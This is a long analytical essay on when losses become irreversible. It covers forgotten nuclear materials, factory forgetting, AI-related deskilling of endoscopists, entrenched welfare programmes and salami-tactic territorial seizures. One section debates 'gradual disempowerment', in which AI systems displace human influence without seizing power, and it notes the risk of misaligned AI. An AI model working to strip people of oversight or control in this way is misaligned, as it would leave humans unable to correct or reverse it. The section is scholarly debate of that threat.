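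In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 so that it could stay in service for another 20 to 30 years. The refurbishment required more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the NNSA had kept few records of how the material was made in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. The only production facility that remained was a pilot plant for making small test quantities.

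The NNSA recognised the danger at the start. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and the agency would consider a substitute material. It carried out none of these plans properly. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed over safety rules. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003 when the money went to other warheads, and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than planned.

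The agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. Its review of another warhead programme lists "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong. The Navy also preferred Fogbank because the material had a record in nuclear tests. The United States had stopped underground testing in 1992, so a substitute would have had to rely on computer models, which were not good enough in 2000. Fogbank had therefore become harder to replace because testing had ended, as well as harder to get because the plant had closed.

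In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO puts the cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

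Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead's nuclear components, explained part of what had gone wrong in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009). The original raw material had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential to the finished product. The modern process cleaned the raw material more thoroughly, which removed the impurity. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had depended on the impurity without knowing it, so they could not have recorded it. For the same reason, asking the retired staff might not have solved the problem, though experienced people might have noticed sooner that the material was different.

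How much of the delay came from lost knowledge is open to dispute. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO's report shows terrible management but does not show a lack of technical expertise. GAO notes that the plant's one-year delay was almost exactly as long as the programme's. If the agency had had the full two years to relearn the process, it might have delivered on time. But it needed those two years, and a new plant, only because it had lost the process, so the $69 million understates the cost of getting Fogbank back. In May 2009 a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that all the problems with Fogbank had been resolved.

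### When hardware and records survive

The NNSA had an easier time with a plastic it no longer made but needed for another weapon, the B61 bomb. It first spent $11 million trying to develop a better material, but the new material would not hold the right shape. The military then relaxed a requirement from the 1960s, which made the original plastic acceptable, and the agency took what it needed from retired B61 bombs. The number of bombs to refurbish had also fallen by about two-thirds, according to GAO. This gave the agency a supply of the plastic but not the ability to make more, so the solution worked only once.

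The F-1 rocket engine is a better example of recovering knowledge from old hardware. Five of these engines lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. NASA kept the plans and several complete engines, despite a popular story that the plans were lost. *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 "moon rocket" engine back to life* (Hutchinson, 2013) describes how young engineers at the agency's Marshall Space Flight Center took one engine apart and scanned its parts to make computer models. In January 2013 they test-fired an original gas generator, the component that drives the engine's fuel pumps.

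The engineers needed the hardware as well as the drawings, because the original builders had done much of the work by hand and made adjustments that the drawings did not show. The recovery was still only partial. NASA's contractors proposed a modern version of the engine with far fewer parts, but nobody has built a complete one. It would restore the old engine's function, which is enough to meet Verbruggen's definition of reversibility, but not the ability to build the 1969 engine.

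Extensive records can survive after a process is abandoned. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989, and *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of its laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings in a vault in Denver. Judging by the experience of Collins's laser builders, anyone using these records to restart the work would probably want to talk to the welders too.

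### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) challenges the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. The weapons designers they interviewed said that calculations alone did not determine whether a design would work, and that newcomers needed years of working with experienced colleagues to develop the necessary judgement. If every country stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, and the last designers died without training successors, a country that wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of the craft.

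Some historical evidence supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but did not test its own until 1949, four years after the war ended. The Manhattan Project had taken about as long. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that scientists at Los Alamos feared that within 10 or 20 years they would lose the ability to maintain the stockpile or restart production, and were assembling an archive to prevent this. However, the laboratories also had an interest in saying that their skills needed funding.

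A country starting again would have some advantages. It would know that a bomb is possible and would have better computers, published physics and perhaps a civil nuclear industry. It might also be content with a crude weapon. In the 1960s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. However, they did not have to produce any nuclear material or build the device, and they had some access to experienced judgement, because the laboratory's staff supplied the results of any experiment they described.

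Fogbank fits both sides of the argument. The United States forgot how to make this important material, then relearned the process within a decade by making it a priority, as Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* points out. But it still had a working nuclear weapons industry. The stronger version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim concerns a world where that industry no longer exists, and there is no good test of it. The weaker version, that restarting after a stop would take years, seems likely to be true. Even a delay of a few years would matter to a disarmament treaty, since other countries would have time to notice and respond.

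### How fast a factory forgets

Economists have tried to measure forgetting in factories that slow down without closing. The usual learning curve assumes that a firm needs less labour per unit as its total past output grows. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that this pattern did not fit Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. The labour needed for each aircraft fell at first but rose again when orders dropped in the later 1970s. He therefore used a model in which experience depreciates, and estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience each month. At that rate, half is gone after 17 months.

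If E is the stock of experience, measured in aircraft, and q is the number built each month, then next month's stock is 0.96E + q. A factory that steadily builds two aircraft a month settles at a stock of 50. If it cuts production to one aircraft every two months, the stock drifts down towards 12.5. If each doubling of experience reduces the labour needed per aircraft by 20%, then each halving multiplies it by 1.25, and the two halvings from 50 to 12.5 raise it by about 56%. The factory never stopped production and could return to two aircraft a month at any time, but the first of those aircraft would need much more labour than before.

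Estimates of how fast knowledge is lost vary widely. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards in the Second World War and concluded that only about 3% of a stock of knowledge would remain after a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, studied the same ships with better data and found much slower forgetting. Both studies infer forgetting from labour hours, so they cannot easily separate what workers forgot from what was lost when workers left. They also do not imply that the loss is permanent. In the formula above, the factory relearns at the same rate as it forgot if orders return. A factory that has closed cannot relearn this way, which may be why the Fogbank restart was so much harder.

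### Skill lost through reliance on AI

An AI system can let a skill decay while the people who had it are still at work. Doctors who leave part of a task to the system may get worse at doing it themselves, and nobody will find out until the system is off. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One purpose is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

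*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study included only examinations done without AI, and it left out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the system. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

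Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

The two groups of patients differed, however. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men.

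Age alone is unlikely to explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. The share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six points, far more than the change in median age suggests. But patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, and they recorded no reason for the referral in more than a third of cases.

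Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be chance. If the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, the rate would probably be lower both with and without AI. A general loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would produce much the same pattern.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends looking while drawing the camera out. Doctors who had begun to hurry would find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. The study found no change in the number of advanced adenomas per examination, so it does not show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

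### Studies that found no loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept a high detection rate, and the others showed no significant change. However, the doctors may have improved with ordinary practice over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

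Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. For this second group, the difference between the first and last periods almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last period.

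This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio, comparing after AI with before, runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also didn't measurably improve while using the AI, so they may not have relied on it much.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it may have more to do with attention than with skill.

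The effect may also depend on what the AI does. Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, report an improvement among doctors in Montreal whose system helped them judge the type of polyp. Doctors may learn something from a system that gives feedback on their judgement that they would not learn from one that points out polyps.

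### Lost skill, less effort or different patients

Researchers could rule out differences between patients by showing doctors the same recorded examinations, with known polyps, before and after a period of using AI. They could also have a second doctor examine each patient immediately after the first and count the polyps the first one missed. They could rule out seasonal changes and events like the Polish suspension of screening by randomly assigning some doctors to use AI and others not to, over the same months. A trial would need roughly 800 examinations in each group to detect a fall from 28% to 22%, and more in practice because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. It would also need many doctors, because it would be measuring changes in the doctors themselves.

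To tell lost skill from reduced effort, researchers need to measure how doctors search as well as what they find. Budzyń and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people's eyes moved less over the screen when AI was marking polyps. If doctors keep this habit when the AI is off, a reminder to look around might restore their detection rate the same day. If they search as long and as widely as before but still miss more polyps, and improve only after weeks of practice without AI, they have probably lost skill. The difference affects the cost of reversing the decline, since a hospital can remind its doctors for almost nothing, but retraining them may be expensive.

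Comparing doctors' unaided skill before and after they start using AI does not work for doctors who learn with it from the beginning. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines the results of randomised trials, notes that every trial measured detection with the system on and none tested trainees later without it. A doctor who has never searched a bowel unaided has no earlier skill to recover. A hospital with only such doctors would have to find someone else to teach them to work without AI.

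## When do policies and institutions become hard to reverse?

Nearly every ordinary law is formally reversible, since the legislature that passed it can repeal it by the same procedure. Yet legislatures repeal some programmes within two years and leave others in place for ninety. A programme can be hard to stop because many of the people who run it or depend on it vote.

### Programmes that create their own defenders

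*Policy feedback* is the effect of a policy on the later politics that determine whether it survives. Pierson described it in a 1993 article, *When Effect Becomes Cause*. A new programme pays people, who then have a reason to defend it and sometimes the means to organise. Other people plan around it. A worker who expects a state pension saves less, and at 64 she can't make up the savings she missed. The programme also employs administrators, who know more about it than its critics do and may lose their jobs if it closes. Few of these people have any stake in the programme before the law passes.

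The cost of reversing a pension policy can grow quickly. In a pay-as-you-go scheme, today's workers pay the pensions of people who have already retired. Suppose this takes 10% of wages. If the government wants workers to save for their own retirement instead, it must still pay the retired, so for decades workers would pay 10% for those pensions and save perhaps another 10% for their own. Had the government switched in the scheme's first year, when hardly anyone had earned a pension, workers would have had almost nothing to pay beyond their own savings.

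Pierson used this in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) to help explain why Margaret Thatcher's government could make deep cuts to an earnings-related pension that Britain had started only in 1978. Ronald Reagan had much less success with Social Security, the American state pension, which dates from 1935. In May 1981, when he proposed cutting early retirement benefits, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against unfair cuts of that kind.

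The best evidence that a programme can create its own defenders comes from Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), which used decades of American survey data. Older Americans were not especially active in politics in the 1950s, but by the end of the century they were among the most active age groups. Over that period, Social Security grew large enough to let most of them retire. Campbell argues that it gave them income, free time and a shared interest, and gave parties and lobby groups a reason to court them.

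Older people also became healthier and better educated over the same period, which could explain much of the trend. Those changes less easily explain Campbell's comparison by income. Richer people usually take more part in politics, but among older Americans, those with lower incomes, who depended most on Social Security, were more likely to take political action about it. Older people also wrote to Congress in greater numbers when politicians threatened their benefits.

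This entrenchment has limits. In 1983 Congress raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but phased the change in so slowly that people close to retirement, whose plans it would have upset, lost nothing.

### Programmes that ended anyway

The 1935 law that created Social Security also created a programme of cash aid for poor families with children, later called Aid to Families with Dependent Children. By 1996 the programme had administrators and about 12 million recipients, but it had not acquired strong defenders, and Congress abolished it that year.

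One reason may be how the programme treated its recipients. Joe Soss (1999), in *Lessons of Welfare*, interviewed recipients and found that many had learned from dealing with their caseworkers that speaking up was pointless. People on disability insurance, which treated them better, had not learned this. So a programme can also make the people who might defend it less likely to speak up.

The 1996 welfare reform did not produce the feedback some of its supporters expected. They thought that once welfare had time limits and work requirements, voters would resent the poor less and support more generous help. In *A Public Transformed?* (2007), Soss and Sanford Schram compared public opinion before and after the reform and found little change. They argue that most voters had strong views about welfare but no contact with it, so the new rules did not affect their opinions.

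Congress has also repealed a programme for older Americans, the group Campbell studied. In 1988 it extended Medicare, their health insurance scheme, to cover more of the cost of long illnesses. Better-off recipients were to pay an extra tax of up to $800 each in the first year, before many of the benefits had begun. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the law in 1989. If the benefits had come first and the tax several years later, the law might have survived.

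Estimates of how often government bodies end depend on which ones researchers count. Herbert Kaufman (1976) found that 148 of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. David Lewis (2002) found that 62% of the agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997. Kaufman's sample overstates the durability of government organisations because it left out those that had ended before 1923, and many end within a few years of being created.

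Abolishing an institution can also create feedback that makes the change hard to reverse. Alfred Kahn, who wrote about the Ithaca trains, led the Civil Aeronautics Board as it gave up control of air fares and routes, and the board closed at the start of 1985. By then airlines had rearranged their routes to suit deregulation, so restoring the old rules would have meant undoing those investments as well as re-establishing the board.

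### Critical junctures

Some political scientists think a few short periods largely determine an institution's course. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen define a *critical juncture* as a period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome, and which is short compared with how long its effects last. A juncture can end with nothing changed, as when a government comes close to abolishing a programme and then keeps it. In Arthur's model, by contrast, every adopter before lock-in shifts the odds equally, so no brief period stands out.

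Researchers disagree about whether anyone can recognise a critical juncture before its results are known. Ruth and David Collier's *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991) defines a critical juncture partly by its lasting legacy, which nobody can observe in advance. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition avoids this problem in principle, because it depends on which options were open at the time. A historian can look for proposals that had serious support and ask what would have happened if they had won, but this still requires estimating the effects of choices that nobody made.

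Social Security paid its first monthly pensions in 1940, but until about 1950 more older Americans received means-tested aid under another part of the same law. An observer in 1945 might reasonably have expected the means-tested programme, rather than Social Security, to dominate later politics. Hindsight can mislead too, because a researcher who searches a durable institution's past for a moment of opportunity will probably find one. A fair test would be to name junctures as they happen and check decades later which had lasting effects.

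### Does government shrink after a crisis?

Wars and depressions are common candidates for critical junctures. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that crises have a ratchet effect on government, which expands during a crisis and then shrinks only part of the way back, ending up larger than it would have been otherwise. Higgs was more interested in government's powers than in its budgets, because laws, agencies and precedents can outlast the spending that came with them.

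Some wartime measures fit his argument well. Britain restricted pub opening hours during the First World War, partly to keep munitions workers sober, and pubs in England and Wales had to close on weekday afternoons until 1988. In 1943 the United States made employers deduct income tax from wages, and they still do. The number of Americans paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to about 43 million in 1945.

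Spending is easier to measure but fits the pattern less well. US federal spending rose from about 10% of national income in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell back to about 11% in 1948. It had risen to near 20% by 1953, when the United States was fighting in Korea and rearming against the Soviet Union. Whether this second rise counts as a legacy of the Second World War depends on how much one attributes the Korean War and the rearmament to that war.

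A test of whether wars permanently enlarge government has to allow for growth that would have happened anyway. Karen Rasler and William Thompson (1985) did this in *War Making and State Making*, using long records of spending and taxes from Britain, France, Japan and the United States. They found that world wars tended to leave lasting increases, while smaller wars generally did not. However, government can evidently also grow a great deal without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, and its public spending still rose from about 10% of national income in 1913 to about 60% in 1980 (Tanzi and Schuknecht, 2000).

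Governments also give up some crisis powers completely. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952. It abolished its wartime income tax in 1816, after the defeat of Napoleon, and did without one until 1842. The evidence supports Higgs's ratchet after the largest wars and for some powers, but not as a general law.

### Change behind unchanged rules

Repeal is the most visible way to change an institution, so people who look only for repeals will think institutions are more stable than they are. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, 2010) describes several less visible ways. In *layering*, people add new rules beside the old ones. A government might leave the state pension alone but subsidise private accounts, so that better-off workers come to rely on those and care less about the state scheme. In *drift*, the rules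 stay the same while the world around them changes. The US federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still $7.25 at the end of 2024, when it bought about a third less than in 2009.

In *conversion*, people use old rules for a new purpose. Thelen's main example is a German law of 1897 that gave craft associations control over apprenticeships, partly to strengthen small craftsmen against the labour movement. Trade unions later helped to run, and strongly supported, the training system that grew from this law.

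Mahoney and Thelen expect layering or drift where opponents can block formal change, because neither requires removing the old rule. Drift is especially hard to catch by checking each step. A legislature that never votes on the minimum wage takes no step to check, yet after fifteen years of inflation it would need a new law to restore the wage's original purchasing power.

### The argument about gradual disempowerment

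*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, and that the loss could become "effectively irreversible". No country has yet replaced most of its people's labour with machines, so nobody has observed whether this would happen.

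The first premise is that economies and governments serve people reasonably well, but only under certain conditions. People influence them directly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. A state depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers, officials and obedience. A government that treats them badly enough risks losing all of these.

The second premise is that AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles. Firms and governments that use it will then outcompete those that don't. As adopters need people less, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues add that some institutions already reward things that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees would.

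The last premise is that losses in one area make losses elsewhere harder to repair. Voters might use the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and persuasion. If people's influence over the economy, culture and government declines at the same time, they may not have enough left in any one area to recover it in the others.

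Suppose a government collects 100 a year in revenue, of which 90 depends on citizens going to work. A general strike would cost it 90, and giving in to the strikers by reversing the latest automation would cost it 30. Each year, AI takes over work that supplies another 8 of the 90. After seven years a strike would still cost the government 34, so it would give in. After eight years a strike would cost only 26, so it would refuse. The eighth step ends the citizens' ability to force a reversal by striking, even though it is no larger than the first seven. The example assumes that the government responds only to money, and citizens who can still vote it out don't need to strike.

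Campbell found that Social Security gave older Americans the time and money to defend it. The changes that Kulveit and colleagues fear would instead take resources away from the people with the most reason to object.

States that live on oil revenue are partly comparable, since they also depend less on taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. It uses the comparison with oil states to argue that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after people. But its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for extensive public services.

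Researchers also dispute whether oil makes governments less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people built while the state needed its citizens can apparently survive when it needs them less, although Norway still needs its citizens to work.

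### Who would still hold power?

The economist Tyler Cowen rejected the argument in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, though he called it one of the smarter ones he had seen. He doubts that humans were ever in control. He also expects many people to own AI, since developers are already copying advanced models cheaply. He says that one person has almost no bargaining power when the rest of society unites against them, but that societies rarely unite this way. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to unite either, least of all Chinese and American ones, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is more likely.

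In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't involve collusion. Each company or government hands decisions to AI because it would otherwise lose to a rival that does, and wide ownership makes that competition stronger. He agrees that nobody was ever in charge of the whole system, but says human preferences shaped events because those in power needed human cooperation. Cowen's lone individual is safe today partly because employers and governments need people like him, and that need would change.

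Mowshowitz seems right about collusion, but he is less convincing when he treats it as nearly certain that owners who keep control will lose. Whether they lose depends on how much human supervision slows a firm down, how fierce the competition is, and whether governments punish firms that operate without human supervision.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from a couple of days' reading, raises a more detailed objection, which is that people may lose their wages but will still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages heavily. On this view, a more likely result is that a small number of people hold most of the power. It is also unclear, according to the notes, why the few dozen leaders of the main countries and AI companies would let themselves lose control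 when they could ask a truthful AI for advice. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI (AI that does what its users intend) is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This objection bears on whether the process can be reversed. If a few owners keep control, they can still reverse the handover, though most citizens cannot. Nobody can reverse it if nobody keeps control. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the second outcome, but even the first would be a lock-in for nearly everyone other than the owners.

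Ownership on paper may also not bring control. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses her savings today can at least go back to work. The comparison with kings is imperfect, because English monarchs lost much of their power openly, through a civil war and a revolution.

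*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests dealing with the problems as they emerge, when people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. This is sensible as long as people can still act on what they learn. In the strike example, citizens who waited seven years would have excellent evidence but only one more chance to act on it.

*Position*, the conference version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may decide alone and requirements for human oversight could slow it. Like other policies, these would last longer if they gave people a reason to defend them. An AI tax that funded monthly payments to every citizen would probably be harder to repeal than one whose revenue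 went into general funds.

### Would people resist in time?

In the fullest criticism of these forecasts from 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that they leave out politics. Kulveit and colleagues, he argues, describe feedback that makes the loss of influence worse, but hardly any that would slow it. People who lose jobs or autonomy may organise against AI, much as English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička sees an early sign of this in the 2023 screenwriters' strike, in which a union demanded rules on the use of AI. He also expects China, the European Union and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

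Besides resistance, Jedlička foresees that workers and firms that depend on the AI industry could form a bloc to defend its expansion, much as Pierson's beneficiaries defend a pension. Policy feedback could therefore help either side, and he does not estimate which effect would be stronger. He also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. His criticism makes it harder to believe that people would lose power smoothly, but their resistance could still fail.

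They might also lose the ability to judge what they are resisting. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a sequence in which institutions start to treat human deliberation as a harmful delay and delegate more to AI. People then get out of practice at governing and eventually can't challenge the decisions. Each step is plausible, but the outcome depends on all of them happening. The colonoscopy studies are relevant to only one step, the loss of skill, and their results conflict on whether it happens.

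*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people use AI assistants today. It distinguishes the disempowerment of a person in a particular situation from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two could be connected, because people working with AI will probably compete with unaided workers before fully autonomous systems do. If the AI-assisted workers win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want, even with a person still involved in every task.

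There is no agreed way to measure the process yet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal framework, even for military systems alone. It warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. Methods used for long-term studies and forecasting might eventually give earlier warning.

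*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a clearer condition for permanence. It rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low score describes only the time of the assessment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, though they may keep formal authority. A country could therefore score close to zero for decades and still recover, as Spain did after the dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975. But Franco's government had depended on Spanish workers, whose strikes were one of the pressures on it.

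## How do states take territory in steps too small to fight over?

A state that wants its neighbour's territory may intend the cumulative result from the start, whereas nobody in the lake example set out to ruin the lake. The state can choose steps too small for the neighbour to fight over.

A *fait accompli* is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept or try to reverse it. *Salami tactics* are a series of faits accomplis, each small enough to avoid serious retaliation. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines the terms in much this way and traces the phrase "salami tactics" to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi. In the late 1940s he claimed to have defeated his rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their own party after another, like slices of salami.

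A fait accompli can be a single large move that the state never repeats. One War on the Rocks article cites Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which was neither gradual nor coercive. In another, the military analyst Michael Kofman objects to stretching the term to cover the conquest of whole countries, and argues that most of the Baltic and Taiwan invasions that worry American planners would be ordinary large-scale conquests.

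### How small violations wear down a commitment

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling compares salami tactics to the behaviour of a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, going slightly deeper each time. No single step clearly calls for punishment, and soon his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

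Schelling thought that most commitments between states, like the parents' rule, are vague at the edges. No government would start a war because a few drunken soldiers had wandered over its border, so a rival can send a patrol across to see what happens. If the other side objects, the rival calls the crossing a mistake. Otherwise, it sends a larger patrol next time and can point to the first as a precedent.

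Taking small steps does not always work. In Schelling's view, the Soviet Union did so in Cuba for a long time without realising that American tolerance had a limit.

### Ten slices

Suppose a territory is worth 100 to the state that holds it. If that state fights, it loses 15 but always wins back whatever the rival has just taken. If the rival seizes everything at once, the defender fights, because it loses 15 to save 100. If the rival takes a tenth, the defender would lose 15 to recover 10, so it gives way. If it judges each of the next nine slices the same way, it loses the whole territory without a fight, although it would have fought if the rival had taken a sixth at once.

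The rival can take larger slices if the defender is less likely to win them back by fighting. If the defender had only an even chance of success, it would fight only for slices worth more than 30, and the rival could take everything in four slices of 25. This gives the rival a reason to make each step hard to undo, for instance by building on the land. In the formal model in *Salami Tactics*, five conditions favour the method: seizures are hard to reverse, retaliating would do the defender serious harm, the rival gives up little to take the land, the defender has little fear of further seizures, and the rival expects further gains.

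The American annexation of Florida met these conditions, according to the same article. In 1810 settlers seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge, then part of West Florida, and declared a republic, which the United States annexed within weeks. The United States took Mobile in 1813, and in 1819 Spain signed a treaty giving up the rest. Spain was fighting Napoleon's armies at home when it lost the first pieces, so it could hardly retaliate, and settlers had carried out part of the takeover.

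### A defender who counts the next slice

A sensible defender would count the slices still to come. When the rival takes the first slice, all 100 is at risk, so a defender who expects to lose it all should fight at once. If one fight is enough to end the campaign, the defender never has to lose more than 15, however thin the slices are, because it can fight over the first slice and keep all the territory.

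So slicing works only if something stops the defender from acting on the total loss. Doubt about the rival's aims could do this. Suppose that a defender who gives way now will always give way, and let q be the chance that the rival will go on to take everything rather than stop after the first slice. The defender's expected loss from giving way is then 10 + 90q, which exceeds the loss of 15 from fighting once q is above about 6%. With a loss from fighting this small, doubt protects the rival only if the defender is nearly sure that the rival will stop.

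If fighting costs 60, the defender would still fight for the whole territory, but it would fight over the first slice only if q is above about 56%. At the third slice, q has to be above 71%. The defender will probably be more suspicious by then, but it also has less left to save. By the sixth slice, only 50 is at stake, so fighting is not worthwhile even if the defender is certain that the rival wants everything.

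Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, analyses a harder problem, modelled on Britain's in the 1930s, in which the defender is also growing weaker relative to its rival. The defender would rather make concessions than fight if the rival has limited aims, but would rather fight as soon as possible if those aims are unlimited. Waiting may help the defender learn which kind of rival it faces, but makes any eventual war harder to win.

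A defender might fight over a nearly worthless slice to show other potential challengers that it is willing to fight. Treisman (2004) argues that this concern for reputation has made the case against appeasement look much stronger than it is. Fighting uses up money and soldiers, so a state that fights over every slice may be unable to resist the next challenger. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024) models a small attack that may precede a larger one. In one type of equilibrium, letting the small attack pass is a sign of strength, contrary to the usual intuition.

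The defender could avoid much of this trouble by committing in advance to fight over the first slice. But when the rival takes that slice, the defender will be tempted to let it go and fight over the next one, and it will face the same temptation then. A fait accompli also changes which side has to start the fighting. Schelling distinguishes *deterrence*, which aims to stop an opponent from acting, from *compellence*, which aims to make an opponent act. While the defender's troops hold a hill, the rival has to attack them to take it. Once the rival's troops are on the hill, the defender has to make the first move, set a deadline, and decide how far the rival must withdraw.

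According to War on the Rocks, the political scientist Ahmer Tarar also attributes military faits accomplis to a commitment problem. In such a problem, two states may fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer because at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it.

### How often states seize land this way

The political scientist Dan Altman, who has collected the most extensive data, defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that one state imposes on another in the hope that the other will accept the loss rather than escalate. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that he counted 112 such seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a state gave up territory in response to a public threat.

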